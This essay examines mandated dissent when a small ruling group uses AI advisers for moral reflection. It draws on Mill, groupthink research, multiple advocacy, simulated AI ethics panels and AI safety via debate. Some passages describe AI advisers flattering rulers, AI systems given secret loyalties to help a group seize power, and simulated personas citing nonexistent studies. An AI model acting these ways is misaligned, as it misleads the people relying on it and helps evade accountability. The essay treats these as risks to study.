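# Required Dissent in AI-Assisted Moral Deliberation: Critics, Devil's Advocates and Opposing AI Advisers

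## What it means to require dissent when rulers reflect with AI advisers

Required dissent is a rule that someone or something must argue against the favoured view during a decision or a process of reflection. Institutions already use such rules for ordinary decisions. A committee may ask one member to play devil's advocate, or an army may set up a team to look for weaknesses in its own plan. The rule is more ambitious when a small, powerful group uses AI systems to work out what it ought to value, because the critic must then question the group's goals as well as its methods. The group also remains free to ignore the criticism.

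### Moral reflection with an AI adviser

AI-assisted moral deliberation means using an AI system to help decide what is right or what matters, not just how to get something one already wants. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, describe two designs that philosophers have proposed for a moral adviser. One takes the user's stated values as given, works out what they imply in a particular situation, and warns the user when bias or fatigue may be distorting a judgement. The other uses Socratic questioning to prod the user to think more carefully.

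Neither design includes an opponent. An adviser that starts from the user's stated values will give a user with bad values well-reasoned advice on how to live by them. A Socratic questioner can unsettle a value, but only while the user keeps answering. Erler and Müller also warn that a company could program its adviser to nudge users towards the company's interests. They suggest reviews by users and experts, certification, and advisers that always give detailed reasons for their recommendations. Most of these remedies need independent people who can inspect the adviser and speak freely about it, and a group that builds its own adviser and controls access to it may have no such people. Habit could make matters worse. On the podcast 80,000 Hours, the philosopher William MacAskill predicted that people will hand over more and more decisions to AI systems and trust the advice more over time.

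Whatever the adviser's design, its user still has to decide how to use it. A reflection procedure determines what people read, whom they hear, in what order, and when they stop as they revise their values. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill for Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill works, uses a comparison with walking to show why these steps matter. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot are still close together whichever way they go, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in direction puts them far apart. Humanity has done very little moral reflection so far, and advanced AI could make far more possible. The essay describes a scenario in which each person runs billions of reflection processes, each simulating millions of years of thought. Different procedures might then lead people to very different values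 even if nobody makes a factual or logical mistake.

The choice of procedure therefore partly determines the conclusion. People who design their own procedure can leave out books that would trouble them, hear the critics last, or stop once they reach the answer they want. If they can run billions of simulated reflections, they can keep the one they like. They can do all of this without conscious bad faith. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which once endorsed polygamy on religious grounds. In 1890, under intense pressure from the US federal government to end the practice, the Church's president, Wilford Woodruff, reported a divine revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. That pressure came from outside the Church, and many people would say its effect was good. When nobody can pressure a group, only its own preferences are left to sway its conclusions.

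### Why the question is sharpest for a ruling group

A ruling group is a few people with enough power to act on their conclusions without anyone else's consent. Few rulers in history have fully fit that description, because even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how AI could end this dependence. If AI systems can do the work of all these people, and their makers train them to be loyal to one person or a small group, the rulers no longer need human supporters, even the close allies who helped them take power. They might also stay in power indefinitely. The scenario assumes AI systems that surpass top human experts at tasks such as weapons development and strategic planning.

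Requiring dissent would be largely unnecessary if a lone ruler with excellent advice would arrive at good moral views anyway. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this idea, partly because of doubts about motive, though they found that a surprising number of people who read drafts of their essay believed something close to it. Someone who wants to help the poor, and believes that this is the best thing to do, may carry on exactly as before on learning that something else is better. Only a person who wants to do whatever is best has a reason to let reflection change their course. A ruler could easily lack that motive, and better advice would not supply it.

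In a podcast interview MacAskill gave three reasons for expecting a poor future under a global dictator, and Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on the philosophical problems of AI, answered each of them. MacAskill began with selection: the climb to absolute power favours manipulative, sadistic and otherwise dark personalities. Dai accepted this as history but doubted that it carries over. Seizing power with AI might take less political manoeuvring and less will to dominate, and more technical foresight, so he could not say whether the winner would have worse values than the average person. (He has a fairly low opinion of the average person's values.)

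MacAskill also argued that concentrated power shuts down some of the ways societies make moral progress, such as people arguing with each other and having to defend their views in public. Dai replied that he fears AI-optimised persuasion will replace human debate and break that process whether or not anyone seizes power. But he added that a ruler wise enough to care about his own moral progress could deliberately set up new mechanisms to support it, with AI help.

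Their remaining disagreement is about trade. MacAskill thinks most people are unlikely to converge on the best moral views, and that a dictator probably won't either. But if many people hold power, the few with good views can bargain for some of what they want, which they couldn't do under a dictator. Dai objected that this ignores acausal trade, a hypothetical kind of cooperation between agents who cannot communicate but can reason about each other's choices. He thinks a competitive world might derail the philosophical progress that acausal trade requires, and he worries more about losing acausal trade than about losing ordinary bargaining.

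Dai said he was quite uncertain about the whole question, and the exchange doesn't settle it. But it does show a problem with mandated dissent, which is one of the mechanisms that Dai's wise ruler might set up. An unwise ruler needs such a rule more than a wise one, who would welcome critics anyway, but has less reason to adopt it.

Dai has also raised a more mundane worry, that AI systems could give different people very different answers. He wondered what Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, tells Musk about philosophy. One cause of such differences is sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to agree with or flatter its user. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* describes a lone ruler surrounded by yes-men who rely on him for everything, and warns that powerful people could also retreat into the company of sycophantic AI systems. An AI adviser may add to this agreement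 because it can turn whatever the ruler already believes into a fluent argument at any hour. He may then mistake the argument for independent confirmation of his own belief.

### The council and its veto

Suppose a council of five people controls the most advanced AI in the world, and no court, parliament or army can overrule it. The council is drafting a charter on who will have a say in the future. One clause gives the council a permanent veto over everything the charter's other institutions decide. The five members sincerely believe that the veto will protect the charter from demagogues, and their AI adviser, which helped draft the clause, has found their reasoning sound. They have agreed that someone must argue against the draft before they adopt it.

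Five members are better than one, according to Forethought, because equals who disagree can challenge each other in a way that subordinates can't. Forethought roughly estimates that most of this benefit comes from increasing the number of powerholders from one to somewhere between ten and a hundred. It admits that the estimate is based on guesswork, and the estimate assumes that powerholders differ from each other as much as two people drawn at random from the living population. Five colleagues who took power together are probably much more alike than that, so the council can't count on its own members for opposition.

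The word "permanent" should be taken literally. The Supreme Court's interpretation of the US Constitution has changed since its drafters died. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that advanced AI could prevent this kind of drift, because a ruling group could encode specific goals in an AI system, keep many backup copies, and use error correction so that the goals never change. If the veto clause is a mistake, later generations may have no way to undo it, so criticism would have to come before adoption.

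### Forms of mandated dissent

The council could satisfy its rule in several ways. These differ most in whether the critics believe what they argue and in who picks the critics.

| Form | Who speaks | Do they believe it? | Who appoints them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | One person or system with the task of arguing against the favoured view | Not necessarily | Usually the group itself |
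| Red team | A group with the task of attacking the plan as an adversary would | Not necessarily; they play the adversary | The group, or a body under it |
| Two-sided debate | A speaker or team for each side | Sometimes; organisers may assign the sides | Whoever organises the debate |
| Convinced opponents | People who hold the opposing view | Yes | The group invites them, or their own side sends them |
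| Opposing AI advisers | AI systems with instructions to argue different sides | Their instructions fix the side, whatever the system would otherwise conclude | Whoever trains and instructs the systems |

Authentic dissent is opposition from someone who holds the opposing view, and only the convinced opponents guarantee it. A devil's advocate on the council's staff may argue against the veto while privately supporting it. One arrangement with opposing AI advisers is AI debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge and each is rewarded for winning. Appointing an AI critic also raises a problem that appointing a human critic doesn't raise in the same form, because the people who choose the AI may also have shaped how it thinks. They may even have given it a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group while appearing neutral.

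Convinced opponents may also fail to challenge rulers effectively. Forethought points out that people without power may depend on the goodwill of those who have it and so hold back unwelcome views, or the powerful may not take them seriously. For example, an opponent who must return home to a country the council controls has reason to soften their criticism.

### What the dissent is supposed to do

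People who call for critics often want them for different purposes, and a form of dissent that serves one purpose well can fail at another.

The most familiar job of required dissent is finding errors. Moorhouse and MacAskill call an error in reasoning "transparent" if the person making it would recognize it once someone pointed it out. A red team should be good at catching these. It might notice that the charter has no rule for filling an empty seat, so the last surviving member of the council would hold the veto alone. The five would gladly fix the wording. That would strengthen the veto without anyone having asked whether the council should have one.

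Asking that question means exposing self-serving motives, which is harder because the listeners have something to lose by agreeing. A critic might tell the council that it would never accept anyone else holding a permanent veto, however good the argument about demagogues. The council may have no answer and still keep the clause. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that his main fear about future moral questions is that people will know what is right and not care. He gave the example of farm animals, saying that information about their suffering is public and easy to find, but people deliberately choose not to look. Exposing self-serving motives therefore requires uptake as well as an objection. Uptake is a real response to criticism, which means answering it or changing the view or the plan because of it.

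A third purpose is to make the result acceptable to outsiders. People who must live under the charter may tolerate a clause they dislike if someone they trust argued their side and got a serious reply. An AI system that simulates their objections might find more flaws than any delegation of real opponents could, yet still leave them feeling unheard. But a delegation can make the charter look legitimate without changing its text, which critics call co-option.

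Forethought observes that much past moral progress came about because mistreated groups protested, went on strike and argued for themselves. Chickens and people who do not yet exist can't do that, and designers could build digital minds that never complain. They are among those with the most at stake in a charter about who has a say in the future, and only others can criticize it on their behalf.

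Defenders of required dissent argue that powerful people seldom notice their own errors and interests without help, so the council should have to face critics before it adopts the charter. Others would give the critics' job to AI systems, because these can make the strongest case for any side and have no career or family for the council to threaten. Sceptics reply that appointing dissenters mostly protects those in power, since the council can hear every objection, keep its veto, and cite the hearing as proof that it listened.

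## The case for requiring critics

### Mill's argument

The best-known case for hearing one's opponents is chapter 2 of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill was attacking censorship, so his immediate conclusion is only that nobody should silence an opinion. Most of his reasons, though, concern what happens to people who never hear their views contested, so they apply equally to a council that silences nobody but doesn't invite its critics.

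If an unwelcome opinion is true, people who refuse to hear it lose the chance to correct a mistake. Being certain that it is false doesn't make them infallible. Mill observed that nearly everyone admits to being fallible, but few people take any precautions against it. He thought absolute princes were especially bad at this because unlimited deference leaves people sure of their opinions on almost every subject. Virtuous people can make the same mistake. Mill's example is Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher, whom he regarded as just and tender-hearted, but who persecuted the Christians.

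Mill accepts the objection that governments must act on beliefs that could turn out wrong, or they would never levy a tax or fight a war. He argues that a government may presume an opinion is true when everyone has had the chance to refute it and nobody has, but not when it refuses to let anyone try.

More often, Mill thought, opposing views each contain part of the truth. Educated Europeans in the eighteenth century admired civilisation and its progress, while Jean-Jacques Rousseau attacked it as artificial and corrupting. Mill thought Rousseau was further from the truth than its admirers, but Rousseau saw the worth of a simple life, which they had missed. A critic can therefore be mostly wrong and still worth hearing. For example, a critic who tells the council to dissolve itself immediately may be wrong about that but right that a veto should expire after ten years.

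When nobody challenges a view, even an entirely true one, people keep repeating it but forget the reasons for it and eventually what it means. Mill pointed to the Christians of his day, who revered the sayings about riches and poverty but lived by the customs of their class. The same could happen with a permanent veto. The people who inherit it might know that it is meant to guard against demagogues without knowing what the drafters meant by a demagogue, and use it against anyone popular.

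Mill noted with approval that even the Catholic Church, which he called the most intolerant of churches, listened to a "devil's advocate" before it declared anyone a saint. But he thought people also needed to hear opposing arguments from "persons who actually believe them" and who do their utmost to defend them, not just from their own teachers with the refutations attached. Where an important truth has no living opponents, he wanted people to imagine some as a substitute and give them the best arguments that a skilful devil's advocate could find. Real critics also need a chance to reply, since nobody can tell whether an answer is any good if the objectors can't say what is wrong with it. A session in which an aide reads out objections and the council's AI adviser rebuts each one wouldn't satisfy Mill.

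Two of Mill's points in the chapter make its argument harder to apply to a ruling group. The Catholic Church let trusted clergy read heretical books so that they could answer them, but kept the books from the laity. Mill thought this produced clever advocates rather than open minds, and a council that studies its critics in private could end up the same way. He also conceded that debate often makes committed partisans more stubborn and mainly benefits calmer bystanders. Those bystanders matter in a free country because they vote, but the council's bystanders can't overrule it, so Mill's argument applies to the council only if some of its five members are still open to persuasion when the critics speak.

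### Groupthink

In *Groupthink*, the psychologist Irving Janis studied the records of American policy disasters to learn why a small group of intelligent people would fail to criticise its own plans. The disasters included the escalation of the Vietnam War and the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba in April 1961 by exiles whom the CIA had trained. He defined groupthink as the way people think when the search for agreement in a close-knit group becomes strong enough to override a realistic appraisal of the alternatives. Members play down their doubts, even to themselves, because they have made the group's norms their own, not because they fear punishment. Those who feel accepted are actually less afraid to speak.

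Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members feel invulnerable, explain away warnings, take their own morality for granted and hold crude stereotypes of their enemies. They pressure anyone who expresses doubt, censor themselves, mistake silence for agreement, and sometimes act as "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information from the leader.

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, sent President Kennedy a memorandum opposing it but said little in the cabinet room, for which he later reproached himself bitterly. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, took him aside at a birthday party and told him to stop pressing his objections because the president had made up his mind. The president invited one outside critic, Senator William Fulbright, to address the group, but then moved on to the next item without asking anyone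 to respond. Fulbright believed what he said, but his criticism made no difference because nobody had to answer it.

In October 1962 largely the same advisers dealt with the discovery of Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the crisis ended without a war. Janis credited changes Kennedy had made in how the group worked. He drew many of his nine remedies from that episode and from the planning of the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for postwar Europe. Janis recommended that the leader ask every member to act as a critic, accept criticism of his own judgement, and keep his preferences to himself at the start. Separate groups should work on the same question under different leaders. Members should discuss the group's deliberations with trusted colleagues, outside experts should come in to challenge the core group, and at least one member should play devil's advocate whenever the group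 evaluates its options. The group should also study its rivals' intentions, split into subgroups from time to time, and hold a "second-chance" meeting after a tentative decision, where everyone can voice remaining doubts.

The devil's advocate is only one item on this list. A leader who announced his preference on the first day and kept outsiders out of the discussion would probably get little from a devil's advocate.

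### Multiple advocacy

In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, the political scientist Alexander George (1972) wanted to turn the constant policy fights inside a large government into an organised debate in front of the president, who would then decide. In these fights, some officials have more staff, better information or easier access to the president than others, so the best-connected officials may win whatever the merits of their views.

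His system demands a lot of the president, who has to make sure that somebody argues for each serious option, make up for inequalities between the advocates, and correct breakdowns in the process before they distort the choice. The president also has to take part and allow enough time for real argument. Without this management, staff can stage a debate in which the only alternatives to their favourite plan are "straw man" options that nobody would choose.

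George gave the daily work to a custodian, the president's national security adviser. He insisted that the custodian should not also recommend policies, defend them in public, carry them out or look after the president's personal power, because those jobs conflict with running a fair argument. By that standard, the council's AI adviser should not organise the hearing on the veto clause, because it helped draft the clause. Destler (1972) objected in a published reply, *Multiple Advocacy*, that George had defined the custodian's role carefully but given very little attention to how the custodian would get the leverage to perform it. This problem is more serious for a ruling group, whose custodian would have only as much leverage as the group chose to grant.

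### How much the Kennedy cases prove

Kennedy's two crises are much weaker evidence than an experiment would be, though people often tell the story as if the same advisers did better only because the procedure improved. Historians dispute how much the procedure mattered. The Bay of Pigs had humiliated Kennedy's team the year before the missile crisis, which might make any group more careful. Janis himself put much of the blame for the Bay of Pigs on faulty intelligence, and he noted that Kennedy probably asked more sceptical questions than anyone else in the room.

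The missile-crisis committee also had critics, including Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who took part at Kennedy's invitation and wrote an unflattering account of how it worked. *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* links his dislike of informal debate to his having less influence in it. The settlement also included a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey, which Kennedy discussed with a few advisers and kept from the rest of the committee. The outcome also depended on the Soviet leadership choosing to back down, which no procedure in Washington could guarantee.

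Janis's theory has a similar problem. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, objects that textbooks have presented it as established fact, and Janis cautioned that his remedies were hypothetical, according to the Yale Alumni Magazine. Later evidence gives moderate support. *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002), which George wrote with Eric Stern, reviewed three decades of research and concluded that practices associated with multiple advocacy had improved policymaking and uncovered avoidable errors. It found devil's advocates somewhat helpful, despite serious difficulties in using them. But governments had adopted multiple advocacy so unevenly that it was hard to evaluate. Experiments can test more directly whether an assigned critic changes anyone's mind.

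### When nothing outside the group can show a mistake

Kennedy's advisers discovered their mistakes within days in 1961, when the invasion collapsed. A moral mistake may produce no such sign. If the council gives itself a veto it should not have, the charter may run smoothly for centuries, and the people with the best reason to complain may never get a hearing.

Mill thought that people correct their errors through experience and discussion together. Where experience gives little evidence of whether a conclusion is right, people have to rely more on discussion. Mill thought that in geometry there is nothing to say for the wrong side, but that in morals most of the argument for a disputed view consists of answering the apparent reasons for its rivals. If he was right, someone who has never considered those reasons has hardly begun to justify the view.

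A ruling group has other signs of quality, but they are weak. The council can check whether its conclusions are consistent, but consistent values can still be bad. It can also look for agreement among people who started with different views, but its members are probably too alike for their agreement to be strong evidence.

The council should be more reassured when the veto survives a strong critic than when it survives a weak one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the council starts out thinking the veto is as likely to be unsound as sound. If it listened honestly to a strong critic, it would keep a sound clause 90% of the time and an unsound one 30% of the time. If the veto survives, the odds that it is sound rise from even to three to one. With a weak critic, the council might keep a sound clause 95% of the time and an unsound one 90% of the time, so the veto's survival would barely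 change the odds. If the council would have kept the veto whatever anyone said, its survival is no evidence at all. A group that wants to know whether it is right should therefore want a critic strong enough to change its mind.

### Why late criticism may come too late

Moorhouse and MacAskill's walkers ended up far apart because of a slight difference in direction at the start. The order in which people hear arguments could also lead them to very different views, because early conclusions become premises for later ones. Suppose the council agrees in its first week that demagogues are the main danger to the charter. It will then judge courts, elections and the veto by how well they stop demagogues. A critic who argues a year later that unaccountable guardians are the greater danger is asking the members to redo all of that work, whereas they would have had almost nothing to redo if they had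 heard the argument on the first day.

Janis found a milder version of this in his cases, where groups failed to reconsider the course they had first preferred even after learning of risks they had overlooked. Nobody has observed reflection on the scale that advanced AI might allow, so any estimate of the effect's size at that scale is a guess.

Putting the critics first wouldn't remove the problem, because whoever speaks first also shapes what follows. A better check, adapted from Janis's proposal for separate groups, would be to have several groups hear the same arguments in different orders and then compare conclusions. If the groups disagree, the council learns that its own conclusion may depend on the order in which it heard the arguments.

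### Why a rule and not an invitation

Leaders can ask for criticism, but those who do tend to be the ones who already listen to it. *Presidential Decision Making* (Pfiffner, 2005) contrasts two American decisions about Vietnam. Dwight Eisenhower, who decided in 1954 against sending ground troops, believed in gathering the responsible people with their different viewpoints and listening to them debate. Lyndon Johnson, who escalated the war in 1965, "wanted no more divisions of opinion", according to a memorandum by John McCone, the director of the CIA. An optional system of critics would have added little for Eisenhower, who already sought debate, and Johnson could have declined to use it.

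Leaders differ in how they take advice, which is a fair reason to vary how criticism is presented, but not to do without it. Pfiffner cites work by Paul Kowert suggesting that some presidents do best with conflicting advice, while others are more comfortable with consensus and a small circle. A uniform rule may therefore suit some leaders badly, and some people take in an objection better on paper than in person. But a leader's comfort with consensus doesn't show that he doesn't need critics, since Mill's absolute princes were comfortable too.

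A rule also makes objecting part of the assigned critic's job, so a staff member in that role is less likely to look disloyal than one who volunteers an objection. And a group can adopt the rule before it knows what it will want to conclude. Two members of the council who would never invite an attack on the veto might still agree, early on, that someone must attack every permanent clause, because they are nervous about what the other three will propose. All five could later vote to drop the rule, so something else would have to prevent that.

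### Must the council hear the case for slavery?

Opponents of balanced debate worry about false balance, presenting a settled question as if it were open. If someone must always argue against the favoured view, a council that favours banning slavery must hear the case for slavery. That seems absurd, and it could do harm. A fluent speaker might win over a member, and the people whose freedom is being debated would have good reason to resent the debate.

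Mill would not have readily excused the council from hearing the arguments for slavery. He thought it strange to support free discussion but object to extreme cases, since people who exempt a principle because it is certain are only certain that it is certain. But he also welcomed the gradual end of controversy over true beliefs, and said that one could almost measure human well-being by the number of important truths that nobody disputes any more. He wanted a teaching device that would keep the difficulties of those truths vivid. For slavery, then, it would be enough for someone to reconstruct the slaveholders' arguments and for the council to work out what was wrong with them. The exercise might even help the council examine its own reasoning. Slaveholders often claimed to be protecting people who couldn't govern themselves, and a council that is about to give itself a permanent veto ought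 to recognize the similarity to its own argument.

A better reply is to require objections to whatever the group proposes to do, especially if the proposal would take power or protection away from someone. A parliament of slaveholders would then have to hear abolitionists, but a council that leaves a ban on slavery in place would not have to hear any critics. Mill leaned toward this view when he wrote that, on open questions, the minority opinion deserves the most encouragement because it represents neglected interests. A duty to answer an objection also does not require giving it equal time.

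This version has a loophole, because the council could declare its veto a settled matter. The rule would have to name in advance some decisions that never count as settled, most naturally permanent clauses and clauses that increase the council's own power.

### Delay and fatigue

Janis admitted that open criticism can prolong debate when a crisis needs an immediate answer, and that it can leave people feeling rejected, depressed or angry. Outside groups also make leaks more likely. Mintz and Wayne, in *The Polythink Syndrome and Elite Group Decision Making*, describe the opposite of groupthink, in which members see the situation in so many different and even incompatible ways that the group suffers from conflict and confusion. A council in that state might never finish its charter. Delay also has consequences, since the five go on ruling while they deliberate.

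Speed matters most in an emergency. George accepted that crises strain multiple advocacy, though he thought they also make it more important. Even with nuclear missiles in Cuba, Kennedy's advisers argued for most of a week before he announced a blockade. A charter meant to last forever can usually wait longer than that, and George agreed that quality should weigh heavily when a decision can't be reversed. The rule could let the council take temporary measures without critics, as long as those measures expire unless a hearing follows, but still require critics before any permanent clause takes effect. Without these limits, a ruling group that dislikes criticism would always have a reason to declare an emergency.

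Fatigue is a stronger argument against constant criticism than against any criticism at all. People who hear a devil's advocate at every meeting may stop listening or start to treat the criticism as a formality. Janis suspected something similar of Johnson's advisers, who chose bombing targets using a checklist that included civilian casualties. He thought going through the list helped them feel morally justified, though he admitted the evidence was scant.

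The council should probably drop the permanent devil's advocate and hold fewer but more rigorous hearings, one while the question is still open and another once there is a draft, with new critics each time. It should answer the main objections in writing and let the critics respond before it votes. It needs critics who believe their objections, have the staff and documents to make their case, and can offend the council without suffering for it. Such people may be hard to find when almost everyone who could do the job is subject to the council's power.

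## The case for using AI systems as the critics

An AI system might raise the objections that people under the council's power are afraid to raise. It won't tire of making an unwelcome point, it can argue from many moral traditions, and it costs far less than a staff of human opponents. People who favour AI critics think these advantages are worth having even though the council could tamper with the system.

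### Criticism without a career to lose

Anthea Roberts puts the proposal most plainly in *The Devil's Advocate*, where she calls for a devil "without a career to lose". Roberts is a professor of international law and the founder of a startup, Dragonfly Thinking, according to her Noema author profile, *Anthea Roberts*. The company has been experimenting with an AI agent that she calls a Critical Friend. She imagines an organisation where every major plan automatically triggers a critique, as it would a financial review. In her example, a team pitches a plan on Monday and receives twelve pages of criticism by email on Tuesday, which people read alone. When they meet again on Wednesday, the head of technology points to one section that the team has to address, and by Thursday the plan has changed.

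Her head of technology knew about the problem all along but couldn't safely raise it alone. The AI critic makes it safer for him to raise it, though he still has to speak. Reading in private probably helps too, because people can form a view before they learn what the boss thinks.

Roberts reports that people find criticism easier to take in when they can't suspect the critic of an ulterior motive. She gives no figures, and she has a product to promote. Her story also depends on a boss who wants the plan to work. An aide who tells the council that the AI is right about the veto has made the criticism his own and can't blame the AI for it.

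*AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* (2024) proposes a similar role, the "provocateur", for AI tools used at work. The tool would offer counterarguments and ask questions, even if that slowed the work down.

### From one moral adviser to several

Roberts's critic attacks plans, whereas the AI moral advisers that philosophers have proposed would help people with their own choices. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, developed the design that starts from the user's stated values. They based it on the philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observer, who knows every non-moral fact, has no personal stake or passions, and is perfectly consistent. Their adviser would also be dispassionate and consistent, but its recommendations would all be conditional on the user's principles.

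Such an adviser can still make its user uncomfortable. Someone who wants to be altruistic as utilitarians recommend might learn that he should give away most of his income. He could then give more, or decide that he isn't a utilitarian after all. Similarly, a council member who believes that no office should escape accountability would learn that the veto breaks her own rule, but a member who puts stability above everything would hear that the clause is fine.

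Giubilini and Savulescu don't want their AI adviser to serve a psychopath as well as it serves a saint. They would add "moral filters", with help from a pool of moral experts, so that it avoids advising anyone to kill or steal. They compare the filters to the basic rules that liberal societies enforce whatever their citizens believe. The comparison fails for a ruling group, because no society has the power to enforce rules on the group, and the group would pick the experts itself.

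Within the filters, users could choose a ready-made adviser, such as a Catholic or utilitarian one, so the council could pick the tradition most favorable to guardians. Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, would instead have users hear several traditions. They reject the idea of AI as an oracle with the right answers because it presumes that people already know things they are still working out. Lara, in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, had proposed a Socratic questioner, which Volkman and Gabriels expand into a set of AI mentors, each trained in a different wisdom tradition and with its own point of view. A Confucian mentor might ask the council how it will educate its successors, and a Quaker one might ask why five people are rushing to decide for everyone else. *AI Moral Enhancement* argues that this variety would preserve pluralism and keep users from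 leaving their moral thinking to a machine.

These mentors need not believe what they argue, so they seem to fall short of Mill's demand for sincere opponents. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, give a reason to think this matters less than it seems. They distinguish advice that people accept on someone's authority from advice that prompts them to see the point for themselves. In their example, two colleagues have a running joke that the other's new paper has botched the statistics. One day the joke makes one of them, a biologist, think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake even though her colleague didn't mean what he said.

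The council could learn from an AI system's objection in the same way. The system might also do its utmost for its side, as Mill wanted, without believing anything. But a sincere opponent is also evidence that a thoughtful person lives by the opposing view and may resist the clause, while an AI system playing that role provides no such evidence.

### A simulated ethics panel

Zohny (2025) tried something close to a panel of rival mentors in *Simulating Ethics*. His system, ADEPT, comes from the Uehiro Oxford Institute and uses one language model to play all six members of an ethics panel. A text file for each persona sets out its guiding principle, the questions it asks, how it decides and which arguments it must avoid. The personas make opening statements, rebut each other and vote in secret, and the system records every prompt, speech and vote.

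The test case was a hospital system with 58 patients and 32 ventilators. The personas chose among four rules. The withdrawal rule gave ventilators to the patients most likely to survive and allowed a committee to take one back if the patient got worse. The lottery rule ranked patients the same way but broke ties with a lottery that favoured people from deprived areas and front-line health workers. The one-shot rule allocated each ventilator once and never took it away for someone else's benefit. A fourth rule, which gave extra points to essential workers, won no votes. Zohny held the debate twice. For the second panel, he replaced a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist with a Kantian and a legal adviser, and kept the other four personas.

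The lottery rule won by four votes to two both times, but its supporters changed.

| Persona on both panels | First vote | Second vote |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care nurse | Withdrawal rule | Lottery rule |
| Consequentialist | Withdrawal rule | Lottery rule |
| Virtue ethicist | Lottery rule | One-shot rule |
| Disability-rights advocate | Lottery rule | Lottery rule |

According to the paper's abstract, all four changed their final positions, but its tallies show that only three changed their votes. In the second debate, the legal adviser argued that English law did not support taking a ventilator from one patient to help another. The consequentialist, who cares about the best total outcome, now counted lawsuits, lost public trust and staff distress, and decided that these harms outweighed the extra lives saved.

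Zohny takes this as evidence that the choice of voices can change the outcome, but the evidence is thin. He admits that two debates are too few to show how consistent the system is. He also set the model to vary its wording from run to run and does not report rerunning either panel, so some votes might have changed even if the members had stayed the same.

His other warnings apply to a council that wants to test its veto. The care ethicist cited studies that don't match any real source. The consequentialist put figures on its new costs without any data, and Zohny calls that reasoning "adaptively convenient". Because one model wrote every speech, the lottery rule's two victories may reflect the model's bias towards solutions that look fair and uncontroversial. Several personas praised the rule for avoiding withdrawal, although its text doesn't mention withdrawal. Whoever picks the personas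 also limits what the panel will discuss. A panel with nobody to speak for future generations may never consider how a permanent veto would affect them.

Zohny's plainer account of the project, in the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics*, describes ADEPT as a laboratory and not an oracle. He warns that language models can produce a polished report for any half-sensible position, which could paralyse a debate. Easily generated criticism has the same drawback, because the council could request a hundred critiques of its veto and a hundred equally fluent defences, and would then need a way to tell which arguments are sound.

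### How AI debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate between AI systems as a way to train systems whose answers are too complicated for people to check. A person who can't judge an answer could ask a second system to point out its flaws. But the person may not be able to judge whether those flaws are real either, so the first system needs a chance to reply, and the two systems continue until the dispute reaches something the person can check.

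Two systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The reward is zero-sum, so neither system benefits from covering up the other's mistakes. The systems improve by playing against copies of themselves, as the best Go programs do, which also keeps the two sides equally strong.

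The case for using AI systems as critics depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a whole story consistent, while an opponent needs to find only one false step. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with two systems advising a traveller on where to go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first system points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express passport service takes two weeks. The judge never hears every consideration, but if both sides play well, each raises the strongest point available, so a single line of argument can indicate how the full argument would have gone.

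The theoretical support comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. A judge who can do only quick calculations can answer only easy questions when working alone. With one adviser, the judge can also handle questions whose answers are hard to find but quick to check, as in sudoku. With two perfect debaters, the judge can settle any question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computation would take longer than anyone could wait. Complexity theorists call this last class of problems PSPACE, and most believe it is far larger than the other two.

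A debate over how many primes there are below a million shows how this works. Suppose one debater gives a false total. When asked how many primes lie in each half of the range, that debater must give a wrong count for at least one half, and the opponent points out which. They then split that half and repeat the process. After about twenty splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge can tell who was lying by checking whether that number is prime, without counting the rest.

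Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy, since real debaters aren't perfect and real judges aren't computers. The original theory also assumed that the honest side could carry out an astronomically long computation to defend a true answer. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces rules under which the honest side can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against a dishonest opponent who uses vastly more. These rules still depend on the judge getting the last step right.

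A small experiment in the 2018 paper tested the idea without human judges. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to a third program, which acted as judge. With six randomly chosen pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest program and a lying one chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name its false digit in advance, but only 74.4% if it didn't. The council should therefore make each adviser commit to a position on the veto before the arguments begin. Trials with human judges are better evidence of how debate would work on real questions.

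Debate in this form also doesn't guarantee dissent, because the two systems choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Irving and colleagues count this as a safety advantage, since neither system has to defend a falsehood. But if both advisers endorse the veto, the council hears no opposition to it. A rule that assigns the sides would guarantee an opponent, but it would sometimes reward a system for defending a claim it has reason to think false. The debates may also take place only in training, after which users can read just the system's opening answer. A mandated-dissent rule would therefore have to require a live debate before the council.

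### The veto clause in a debate

Suppose the council has two AI advisers debate the veto, with, say, one point for the winner and minus one for the loser. The draft charter claims that no republic whose guardians held a veto has ever fallen to a demagogue. The opposing adviser names a republic that did and quotes its constitution. The defender replies that those guardians could only delay laws, not block them. The dispute now depends on one sentence of that constitution, which the judge can read.

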